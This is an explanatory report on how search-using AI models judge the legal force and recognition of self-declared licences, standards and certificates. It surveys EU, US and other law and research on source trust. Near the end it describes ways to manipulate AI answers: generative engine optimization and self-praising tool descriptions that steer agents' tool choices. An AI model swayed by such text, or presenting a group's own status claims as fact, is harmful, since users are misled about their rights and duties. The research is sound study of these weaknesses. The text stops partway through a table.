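# How AI models with web search judge self-declared standards, licences and certifications

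## What the question is and how a search-using model answers it

A normative document sets out what people or systems should, must or may do. Examples include laws, standards, licences, codes of conduct and charters. Parliaments and established standards bodies issue some of these documents, but anyone with a website can publish one and describe it as official. A self-declared instrument is a standard, licence, framework or certificate whose standing rests on the word of whoever wrote it or holds it.

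Many AI chatbots now answer questions by searching the web. A language model that answers from documents it looks up is called a retrieval-augmented model. When someone asks such a model about a self-declared standard, licence or certification, the answer has to cover both what the text requires and its standing, meaning its legal force, official recognition and use. If the model gets the standing wrong, a company might pay for a certificate that no regulator accepts, or an artist might rely on a licence that no court would enforce. Few researchers have directly measured whether models overstate this standing, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as how models choose between conflicting sources.

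Suppose six people who want artists to control the use of their work in AI training write an "Open Training Consent Licence". It requires any company that trains a model on a marked work to ask first and keep a public record of the reply. On their website, they call it "the global standard for AI training consent", display a round blue seal, and offer a certificate to any company that declares itself compliant. No legislature or regulator has mentioned the licence, and no standards body has reviewed it. Two small start-ups show the seal, and nobody checks what they do. A user then asks a chatbot whether AI companies have to obey the licence.

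A good answer would be that companies have no general duty to follow the group's standard for training consent, though this might differ for a company that accepted the terms or needed permission anyway. It would also make clear that "global standard" is the group's own description. Telling the user that AI companies must comply with the global standard for training consent would be a bad answer.

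### From the question to the answer

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, its model Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including facts about particular organisations, and answers from its training when the request draws on stable knowledge. A question that names a recent licence should therefore trigger a search. The principle that a stranger's licence does not bind everyone is stable knowledge, which the model has to supply from training because the group that issued the licence is unlikely to state it on its website.

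Next the system turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for herbicides, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and for ways to prevent them.

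For the invented licence, a likely query is "Open Training Consent Licence requirements for AI companies". The user asked *whether* companies must obey the licence, but this query is a search for what they must do. Using the licence's exact name also favours pages that contain it, and for a young document those will mostly be the group's own. Researchers call such a shortage of reliable material a data void. A further query about the licence's legal status or its critics would turn up some reasons for doubt. But the model may not run one, because Anthropic puts single-fact questions at one to three searches and comparative research at ten or more, and "do companies have to obey this?" looks like a single-fact question.

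The search engine then ranks pages. OpenAI says its ranking uses several factors meant to surface "relevant, reliable information", and Google's AI features rely on the company's ordinary ranking systems. But a relevant page may not be reliable. The philosopher Patrick Wilson drew this distinction in 1968. As White (2019) explains it in *Patrick Wilson*, "descriptive control" is the power to call up every text that fits a neutral description, such as containing a certain word, while "exploitative control" is the power to get the best text for one's purpose. Matching a query to pages about the licence mostly provides descriptive control, but the user wants exploitative control.

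Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic service that used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union. Experts reviewed 187 web-search answers and flagged at least one cited source in 65 of them (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant, even though the model had instructions to prefer authoritative sources. Neither the fluency of an answer nor its fit to the topic predicted whether its sources were sound. The study covers political information in a small language, so the 35% figure should not be applied to licences. The lack of any link between fit and trustworthiness seems more likely to apply, since a self-declared instrument's own page will nearly always be on topic.

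Text from the selected pages then enters the model's context, the material it can draw on as it writes. In basic web search, every result goes in. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results first to keep only the relevant parts. This reduces cost, but the filter could keep the sentence about a "global standard" and drop the line on another page explaining that six volunteers wrote the licence last spring.

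Finally, the model writes an answer, combining the retrieved text with what it learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that, when retrieved texts conflict, models tend to favour passages that are more relevant to the question, that agree with what they learned in training, or that repeat a claim found elsewhere in the results. If a licence is brand new, the model can compare passages about it only with its general knowledge of how licences work. The preference for repeated claims is also a worry, because a group's website, its press release and a blog that copied the press release look like three sources even though the claim comes from the group each time.

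A status claim is a statement about a document's standing, as opposed to its contents. In this last step, a model may treat such a claim in several ways. It may keep the attribution ("the group describes the licence as a global standard"), which is accurate. It may drop the attribution and present the group's description as its own. It may also change "standard" to "requirement", a word the group itself might have avoided. Or it may add a caveat that the group left out, such as that no law refers to the licence. A model endorses a retrieved claim when it presents the claim as its own advice, beyond listing or quoting it. A user who asks "do they have to?" is looking for this kind of advice. Models can endorse a claim soon after it is published. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal page and saw mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a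 day.

Citations let a user confirm that the group made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Each of Claude's web citations includes up to 150 characters of the cited text, which is enough to quote "the global standard for AI training consent" in full. A user who clicks through will find exactly those words on the group's site. OpenAI advises users to open the sources and to rely on an authoritative one when accuracy matters. This is sensible, but users must then decide for themselves which source is authoritative, a judgement they had hoped to leave to the model.

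Wilson also distinguished between a consultant, who knows a literature firsthand and can make recommendations, and an aid, who finds texts that fit a description without vouching for them. A chatbot writes like a consultant, but much of the process behind its answer is the work of an aid.

### Four questions inside the word "official"

"Official" and "global standard" each run together several questions that have separate answers:

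- Does the document bind anyone? This is its legal force, the capacity to create duties or rights that a court or regulator will enforce. The invented licence has none over AI companies in general.
- Has a public authority or an established standards body accepted it? This is official recognition, and the licence has none.
- Who follows it? Adoption is the extent to which the parties a document addresses use it. Here that means two start-ups, out of all the companies that train models.
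- Does anyone check? The start-ups' certificates are self-certification, a party's own declaration that it meets the requirements. Some laws give such declarations weight and others ignore them. In this case nobody inspects anything.

These questions can have any combination of answers. Nearly every engineer in a field may follow a technical convention that no law mentions, and millions of people may ignore a law that binds them. A model can therefore move from a true answer to one question to a false answer to another through steps that each seem small. For example, it may reason that because two companies use a licence, the licence is an industry standard, and that companies must therefore comply with it.

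For the *contents* of the licence, the group's page is the best source there is. If a user wants to know whether the licence demands a public record, the text settles it. Its standing depends on what other people have done, on whether a legislature passed something, a standards body accepted the text or companies signed up. The group can report those things but cannot make them true by writing them down, and it has an interest in reporting them generously. (The exception is a statement against interest. If the group wrote "this is a voluntary draft", that would be good evidence, because the group gains nothing from it.)

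Google (2024) gives much the same advice to its web page quality raters. What a site's owners write about themselves can be "an important starting point", but raters should be sceptical of it and look for independent reviews, expert recommendations and news articles. To research IBM, for example, the guidelines recommend searching for IBM while excluding IBM's own site. Under the guidelines, having no reputation counts neither for nor against a small site. The same would apply to a new licence that nobody has written about yet.

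*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged live websites. The historians and students often fell for official-looking logos and domain names because they stayed on the site they were judging. The fact checkers scanned the site quickly, then opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics with the similarly named American College of Pediatricians. All the fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students. A retrieval-augmented model can check other sites quickly, but this helps only if its queries lead it off the site of the group it is judging.

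### Authority, credibility and calibration

Wilson's 1983 book *Second-Hand Knowledge* is about how people learn most of what they know from others. He called the influence that one person rightly has on another's thinking "cognitive authority". Blechinger (2023), in *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, quotes his line that "No one can be an authority all by himself". Wilson treats authority as a relationship, so a person can only be an authority for someone else. Expertise is different, since the last person on earth could still be an expert. Authority also comes in degrees and holds only within a sphere, so someone may have great authority on copyright and none on medicine. A recognised authority can confer authority on another, which is roughly what happens when a standards body accepts an outsider's text. The six authors may well be experts on consent, but declaring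 their licence the global standard does not make it one.

Source authority applies this idea to publishers. It is how far a publisher should be trusted on a given question before anyone reads the text. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a search on whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. The search might return the Mayo Clinic, which says it does not, and lifestyle blogs that say it does. A model that preferred the smoother prose could side with the blogs. The paper also tests five small open models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, on judging the authority of web domains, and compares their scores with PageRank, a score based on links from other important sites. When the models scored a whole list of domains at once, showing them text from the pages lowered the correlation with PageRank, from 0.74 to 0.63 for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and from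 0.66 to 0.27 for Llama-3-8B. When they scored domains one at a time, the text made much less difference.

These models are far weaker than the ones behind chatbots in late 2026, so the drops may not be the same size today. PageRank is also an imperfect measure of what Wilson meant, because it gives a domain the same score on every subject. A famous code-hosting site would score very highly, even though anyone can upload a licence to it.

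Credibility, by contrast, is a quality that the reader perceives. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, say it is made up mainly of trustworthiness and expertise, and distinguish four kinds. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, for instance that an organisation with "Institute" in its name does research. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, such as a prize, a title or a favourable test. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, and experienced credibility from dealing with the source over time. A credibility cue is any feature that suggests trustworthiness, and cues can mislead. The blue seal looks like reputed credibility, as if someone had examined the licence and approved it, but it is only a surface feature because the group drew it themselves. Labels alone can also affect how credible something seems. Tseng and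 Fogg describe an experiment in which participants found a technology more credible when the researchers called it a "specialist" than when they called it a "generalist", with nothing else changed.

They also name two errors. Gullibility is believing a source that does not deserve it, and incredulity is rejecting one that does. For documents, the corresponding errors are overstatement, giving a document more standing than it has, and understatement, giving it less. Telling the user that all AI companies must obey the invented licence would be overstatement. If a company had signed a contract accepting the licence's terms, it would be understatement to tell an artist that the licence was meaningless because no government had recognised it. The artist might then give up a valid claim. Since the four questions have separate answers, a single sentence can overstate a document's legal force and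 understate its adoption.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence of claims and how often they prove true. If a model makes many status claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. In general, for every level of confidence p,

P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p.

Chatbots seldom express their confidence in such claims as a number, so researchers have to infer it from the wording: "is binding" is stronger than "appears to be binding", which is stronger than "its authors describe it as binding". A well-calibrated model can still give unhelpful answers. If one self-declared instrument in ten had official recognition, a model that gave every one of them a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would learn nothing about the particular licence they asked about. A model that overstates half the time and understates the other half may also look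 balanced on average, so a fair test has to count the two kinds of error separately.

There are three main views of how models judge self-declared standards, licences and certifications. One is that models repeat a document's description of itself as fact, because they give more weight to its wording than to who wrote it. Another is that models already rank sources sensibly, trusting governments and established institutions more than unknown authors. The third is that mistakes come mainly from the search results, because a model that receives only pages from the group making the claim has little else to judge it by.

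## Where standards, licences and certificates get their force

Testing these views requires correct answers to compare with the models' answers. A document gets its force from something outside it, which can be a statute, a property right, an agreement or an official's power over the reader. It can therefore have standing even when only its author vouches for it, and this is often the case. Volunteers and companies wrote the licences on most open-source software, and courts enforce them. Kettle makers certify their own kettles, and European law accepts the result. An online certificate for a service dog, however, gives its buyer no rights, because nothing outside the certificate backs it.

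### Enactment

A legislature can give a text force by passing it, as the EU did with its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. But a correct claim about the Act's standing needs a date, because its rules apply in stages and the schedule has changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act just before many of its rules were due to apply. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission would enforce the rules on prohibited practices and general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026. The rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also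 gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

So although the AI Act is law, a company selling software to screen job applicants does not yet have to meet its high-risk rules. A web page from 2025 will probably give August 2026 as that company's deadline. The page was right when it was published, but a model that relies on it now will overstate the law.

A text's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) labelled more than 8,000 references in international court decisions and UN resolutions by type, and had to separate treaties from non-binding texts. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement between states can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation". A text called a "Declaration" may therefore bind the states that made it or only set out their aims.

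Laws can also come with voluntary texts that look much like law. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on the AI Act's transparency rules. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), companies can use another code, on general-purpose AI models, to show that they comply with the Act, but it binds only those that sign it. The EU's 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's duties, but it can choose another way of meeting them.

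### Private standards that a law takes in

A law can make a privately written standard compulsory by naming it and requiring compliance, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, ASTM International, a private US standards organisation, publishes a toy safety standard called ASTM F963. The standard was voluntary until Congress made it mandatory through the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. A company that sells a non-compliant toy in the US now breaks federal law.

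Under the general US rules on incorporation, a federal regulation incorporates only the edition of a standard that it names, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency acts. Toys are an exception. When ASTM revises its toy standard, F963, and notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the new edition becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the Commission objects. A model that finds the newest edition of some other standard on its publisher's website could easily be wrong to call it legally binding.

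The same text can be both law and a private model code. In the 1990s two small Texas towns, Anna and Savoy, adopted a building code that a private association, the Southern Building Code Congress International, had written and sold. Peter Veeck bought a copy and posted it on his website as the towns' building code, which led to a copyright dispute. In 2002 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that anyone could copy the text as the law of Anna and Savoy, though the association kept its copyright in the text as a model code. Builders in towns that had not adopted the code had no duty to follow it.

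### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU uses a less strict method for products, called a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For AI, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC. The Commission made its request in 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that takes another route must demonstrate compliance itself. The presumption starts only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Schwab and colleagues point out that Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives the presumption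 only to harmonised standards referenced there, which excludes codes of practice.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. Its standing changed over several months in 2026:

- In June the standards bodies approved it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described the reference in the Official Journal as still to come.
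- In July they published it, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. Anyone could now buy and use it, but it gave no presumption.
- On 14 October it became applicable as a harmonised standard, after a Commission decision appeared in the Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched its edition of the standard on 23 July. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was nearly twelve weeks early and too broad, because the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and a quality management system is only one part of the Act. BSI is one of the most authoritative publishers on standards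 that a model could find, but it also sells this one. A model that ranked sources by authority alone would probably repeat the claim.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate has an outside body audit its management system. The certificate gave no presumption of conformity under the AI Act before October 2026, because EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 would gain the presumption only if the Commission cited it in the Official Journal too, and a European edition would need the same citation.

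The two standards also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves an organisation considerable freedom to set its own objectives for AI, while EN 18286 follows the Act, which aims to protect the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value, because a customer can make it a condition of a contract and someone from outside has at least examined how the company manages AI.

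Private bodies write texts with these legal effects, so how they work is now a public question. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed.

### Copyright and contract

People with no official role can write a licence that courts will enforce, as long as the person who applies it to a work owns the copyright. Copyright law forbids most copying of other people's software, pictures and text without permission. A licence grants that permission and can attach conditions. Someone who copies without meeting the conditions has no permission, so the owner can sue under copyright law, which applies to everyone.

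The best-known US case is about DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the volunteer group that wrote it. Its files came with the Artistic License, which lets anyone copy, change and distribute the software "provided that" they mark their changes and meet some other terms. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that contained parts of these files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the origin of the files and any description of what had changed. Jacobsen sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the case continued.

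The outcome depended on whether the terms were covenants or conditions. A covenant is a promise, and someone who breaks it still has permission to copy. They owe only what contract law awards for the breach, which may be very little when the software is free. A condition limits the permission, so someone who copies without meeting it infringes copyright. The trial court called the licence "intentionally broad", treated its terms as covenants and refused the injunction.

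In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court and held that a public licence can set conditions enforceable through copyright. The licence called its terms conditions and used the phrase "provided that", which usually marks a condition in California contract law. The judges also rejected the idea that a free licence protects nothing of economic value, since programmers who give code away can gain market share, reputation and improvements from strangers. They sent the case back to the trial court, which again refused an injunction, this time for lack of evidence of harm. The parties settled in 2010.

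In this case the wording of the licence affected its force only because Jacobsen held a copyright. The same applies to the invented Open Training Consent Licence from the opening section. An artist who publishes a picture under it may be able to enforce it against a company that needed permission to train on that picture. Whether the company needed permission depends on copyright law, which the six authors cannot change. In the US, the fair use doctrine allows some copying without permission. In the EU, companies doing text and data mining may generally copy works they can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has reserved the rights, for instance in machine-readable form. If the artist's notice counted as such a reservation, an EU directive would give this self-declared text legal effect.

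A contract can also bind people to privately written terms, but only if they agree to them. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains how US courts decide whether a website's users have agreed to its terms. With "clickwrap" terms, a user ticks a box or presses a button to accept. With "browsewrap" terms, which are by far the most common, the site only links to the terms, often at the bottom of the page, and treats continued use as acceptance. Courts are reluctant to enforce browsewrap terms, but may do so if the user knew about them or a reasonable user would have noticed them.

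Atkinson argues that a company whose bot copies a page of terms has actual notice of them, so a ban on scraping for AI training should bind the company. This is a proposal for how courts should rule, and a model would overstate it by presenting it as settled law. In the US, federal copyright law also sometimes overrides contract claims over copying.

Open-source licences have also been widely adopted without official approval. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, collected 12,180 software projects that use language models, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. The MIT licence covered 26.5% of these items and Apache-2.0 covered 22.2%. Another 35.4% declared no licence at all. Under copyright law, the owner normally keeps the rights to a work unless they grant permission, so an AI model with web search would normally be wrong to take a missing licence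 to mean that anyone can use the work.

Wide use of a licence also does not show that people comply with it. Wang and colleagues found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined, such as a project granting permissions that a model it depended on did not allow. The researchers flagged these as mismatches between terms, and no court has ruled on them. The team reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing.

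A standard can also have official recognition without legal force. SPDX, a format for recording which licences a piece of software uses, became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but this created no general duty to use it.

### Self-certification with a regulator behind it

EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that US protection was adequate for companies in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A company joins by certifying itself: it declares to the US Department of Commerce that it follows the framework's privacy principles, makes the same commitment in its public privacy policy, and renews the declaration every year. The Department reviews the application and adds the company to a public list. More than 2,800 companies had joined by the Commission's first review in October 2024.

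Joining is voluntary, and no official inspects a company's databases before it joins. But a company that joins makes a public promise, which the US Federal Trade Commission can enforce by treating a breach as a deceptive business practice.

The standing of these certificates still depends on the Commission's decision. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the decisions behind two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Companies' certificates then stopped providing a legal basis for data transfers from the EU, even if the companies had kept every promise. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the 2023 decision, and the challenger appealed. A model relying on an old page about Privacy Shield could confidently give an answer that has been wrong since July 2020.

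Product safety law uses self-certification on a larger scale. Under the EU's Low Voltage Directive, a kettle manufacturer assesses the kettle's safety, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product. No authority or outside laboratory has to approve the kettle before it goes on sale. National inspectors can later demand the file, test kettles from shops and order unsafe ones off the market. For riskier products, such as many medical devices, the law requires an outside assessment before sale.

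The CE mark on a kettle is the maker's own declaration that it meets EU requirements, so a model that calls the kettle "EU-approved" overstates what the mark means. A model would also be wrong to dismiss the mark as marketing, because the company cannot legally sell the kettle in the EU without it. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Providers of most high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those for hiring and education, will assess their own compliance, while some biometric systems will need an outside assessor.

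### Guidance from an authority with power over the reader

Official guidance that creates no legally enforceable duty is called *soft law*. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the US and China, and found that only 22% were in binding law. Most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements, with "must" or similar language, were outside binding law. A model that judged legal force from mandatory wording would often be wrong about these provisions.

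Soft law is also not always optional. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note on AI for the financial institutions it licenses. Among other things, institutions are to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Schwab and colleagues classify the note as soft law because of its legal form, but expert reviewers told them that it operates as hard law in practice, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

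In Japan, pressure to meet a standard can come through public purchasing. A 2026 government guideline on buying and using generative AI includes check sheets of testing requirements for suppliers. The guideline creates no legally enforceable duty, and companies have to meet the requirements only if they want to sell to the government. An interviewee told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

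India's FREE-AI report proposes AI safeguards for the financial sector, including adversarial testing and independent audits. The researchers found that it contained no provisions a regulator could enforce in practice, while four financial documents from the UAE, Korea, the UK and Israel all did. An advisory committee wrote the Indian report, which contained no instructions to financial firms from their supervisor.

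The evidence for the Japanese and UAE cases comes from a few experts. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have discovered the Japanese practice from the documents alone, because their method records legal form. A retrieval-augmented model that finds only the guidance has the same problem. It could correctly report that the UAE note is non-binding and still give a bank dangerous advice if it didn't also find out who supervises the bank.

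### Certificates for service and emotional support animals

Some self-declared instruments, such as llms.txt, a proposed file format for guiding AI models around a website, have no such support and don't claim any. Commercial animal registries in the US are websites that sell certificates, identity cards and vests for "service dogs" and "emotional support animals". They are more troublesome because buyers may believe they are getting legal rights. Some use names and seals that look official.

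Under the Justice Department's regulations for the Americans with Disabilities Act, a service animal is a dog individually trained to do work or perform tasks for a person with a disability. A dog that only provides comfort by being there does not qualify. When the need is not obvious, staff at a shop or restaurant may ask whether the person needs the dog because of a disability, and what task the dog can perform. They may not demand a certificate. According to the Department's guidance, documents sold online convey no rights under the Act, and the Department does not recognise them as proof that a dog is a service animal.

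A dog needs training to count as a service animal, and buying a certificate does not change its status. A model therefore has to judge the certificate and the dog's status separately. If it told a blind user that their trained guide dog had no right to enter a shop because its registration was invalid, it would be right about the registration but would make a harmful mistake about the law.

A regulator's backing can give self-certification force, as US air travel shows. Under rules that took effect in January 2021, US airlines may treat emotional support animals as pets. For service dogs, they may require a US Department of Transportation form on which the passenger attests to the dog's training, behaviour and health. The form is still self-certification, but federal rules give it a role that they don't give a card from a private registry, and a passenger who knowingly lies on the form risks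 a federal penalty.

Housing falls under a separate statute, the Fair Housing Act, so an animal that does not count as a service animal in a restaurant may still qualify for an accommodation in a rented flat. That depends on the tenant's disability and need for the accommodation, and the Act gives commercial registries no role in deciding either. California also requires businesses that sell certificates or vests for emotional support animals to tell buyers in writing that the item does not entitle the animal to the rights of a service dog.

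### The instruments against the four questions

The table applies the four questions from the opening section to these examples, as of early December 2026. Where it gives no usage figure, a model should find separate evidence before claiming that the instrument is widely or rarely used.

| Instrument | Does it bind anyone? | Has a public authority or standards body accepted it? | Who follows it? | Does anyone check? |
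|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, EU legislators enacted it | Compulsory where it applies; no compliance figure | The AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only companies that sign | Yes, the Act provides for such codes | Signatories; no figure | The AI Office supervises model providers |
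| ASTM F963 toy standard | Yes, makers and importers of toys sold in the US | Yes, Congress made it mandatory | Compulsory | Outside laboratories test toys, and a federal agency enforces the rule |
| EN 18286 | No, but since October 2026 it gives a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers | Yes, CEN-CENELEC and the Commission | No figure | The provider itself, or an outside assessor for some systems |
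| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Not by itself; a contract can require it, and it gives no AI Act presumption without a Journal citation | Yes, as an international standard, but not as a harmonised standard under the Act | No figure | A certification body audits the organisation |
| Open-source licences such as MIT and the Artistic License | Yes, people who need the licence to copy the work | They need no official approval; a US appeals court has held that such terms can be enforceable | MIT covers 26.5% of the AI-related items in the sample above | No routine check; the copyright owner has to act |
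| Browsewrap website terms | Sometimes, if users had enough notice | They need no official approval | Very common on websites; no figure for compliance | The website owner has to act |
| EU-US Data Privacy Framework certification | Yes, companies that choose to join | Yes, while the Commission's 2023 decision stands | More than 2,800 companies by October 2024 | The Commerce Department reviews applications, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce promises |
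| CE marking on a kettle | Yes, the maker must add it before selling in the EU | Yes, EU law defines it, but no authority approves each kettle | Compulsory for products it covers | The maker first, then national inspectors |
| UAE central bank guidance on AI | Not as law, but licensed institutions risk their licence by ignoring it | Yes, the central bank issued it | No figure | The central bank supervises the institutions |
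| Japanese guideline on government purchases of generative AI | Not as law, but suppliers must meet its terms to sell to the government | Yes, the government issued it | No figure | Government buyers check suppliers |
| Certificate from a commercial animal registry | No, and it gives its holder no rights under the Americans with Disabilities Act | No, the Justice Department does not recognise it as proof | No official figure | No federal authority checks the animal for it |

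## The view that models believe what documents say about themselves

On one view, models often answer as if a licence were binding because its own text says so, although announcing that a licence is binding cannot make it so. The argument is that a language model gives most weight to text that closely matches the user's question and answers it directly. The home page of a self-declared standard usually does both, because it is meant to explain what the standard is and who should follow it. The model then repeats the page's claims about the standard's status, whether or not anyone else accepts them.

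If this view is right, better search results would not be enough to stop models overstating a document's standing. A model would still do so when its search had also found a sceptical page, because the authors' own page would fit the question better.

### How well a page fits the question

The best early evidence comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024). In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, they used five models released in 2023 to study which web pages persuade a model when the pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. They showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, told it to use only that text, and recorded which side it took. The set for Llama 2 had 238 questions and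 2,208 passages.

They scored each passage by its win rate, the share of these contests in which the model sided with it. For a "yes" passage p on a question q,

WR(p, q) = share of opposing passages p′ for which the model answers "yes" after reading p and p′.

The researchers ran each pair in both orders, since models can favour a passage because of its position. Four of the five models favoured passages much more often when they were closer in meaning to the question. The exception was GPT-4, the strongest of the five. Reliance on relevance may therefore weaken as models improve, though one model is weak evidence for this. Readability made no difference.

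The team then edited passages on the "yes" side and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in more objective or technical language had no effect or made it less convincing. Making the passage more relevant helped considerably, even when the edit was only an opening line saying that the text was about the question. Adding one sentence that made the passage's answer obvious also helped considerably.

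Stating an answer plainly made a text more convincing to models, but a more confident style did not, so these results only partly support the common suspicion that models fall for text that sounds sure. For the invented Open Training Consent Licence, the sentence to worry about would be "AI companies must comply with the Open Training Consent Licence", however mildly the rest of the page was written. A lawyer's article explaining that private groups cannot bind strangers would be much better evidence, but it would match the question less closely because it would not mention the licence.

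Wan and colleagues hid the web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the models often could not tell a regulator from a hobbyist. The results therefore do not show that the models would have ignored the difference. However, the AuthorityBench tests of small models suggested that the text of a page can worsen a model's judgement even when it can see the publisher. Wan and colleagues also made the models answer yes or no, whereas a chatbot can report who makes a claim without taking a side.

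The models' ratings of how convincing a single passage was, on a scale from 1 to 5, had little to do with the win rates. Asking a chatbot whether it finds a source convincing may therefore reveal little about how much that source influences its answers.

A later paper, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), found that language models used unreliable evidence to answer more questions correctly, but their confidence did not reflect how unreliable the evidence was. If the same happens with status claims, an answer based on a group's own website could sound as certain as one based on a statute.

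### Getting into the answer

Website owners have an interest in getting AI search engines to quote them. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) called editing pages for this purpose "generative engine optimization". Their edits raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, though the effect varied by subject. They also reported promising results on a commercial AI search engine with millions of users. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the edits that worked included adding citations, statistics and references to authorities.

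This does not necessarily contradict Wan and colleagues, who found no benefit from adding references. Visibility measures how much of an answer comes from a page, while a win rate measures how often the answer adopts the page's conclusion. An answer could quote the "global standard" claim prominently and then state that no regulator recognises the licence, and the page would still score well on visibility. The work on visibility is therefore good evidence that a group can get its page into an answer by editing it, but much weaker evidence that the answer will endorse the group's claims.

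*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) extended the idea with a method that identifies rules for what AI search engines favour and rewrites pages to follow them. The rewrites beat earlier methods on three datasets. They also worked for pages that started with little visibility, as a new licence would.

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* points out that most of these experiments keep the set of retrieved pages fixed. They measure what happens after a search has found a page, so they cannot show how often a search would find it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds that work on wording often neglects page structure and how the software extracts text; these matter because a claim has no effect if the model never receives it.

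### Tools that praise themselves

The largest effects of self-praise come from experiments on software tools. An AI agent often has to choose between similar tools, such as two functions that look up the weather. Under the usual protocols, the model receives only each tool's name, its description and the inputs it takes, and developers can write whatever they like in the description.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use. For each request, they gave the model two copies of the tool it needed and changed the description of one. They ran every request with the copies in both orders, because position strongly affected the choice. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

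The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool, divided by how often it correctly used the unedited copy. A value of 1 means no preference.

| What the edit claimed or changed | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and the model should use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
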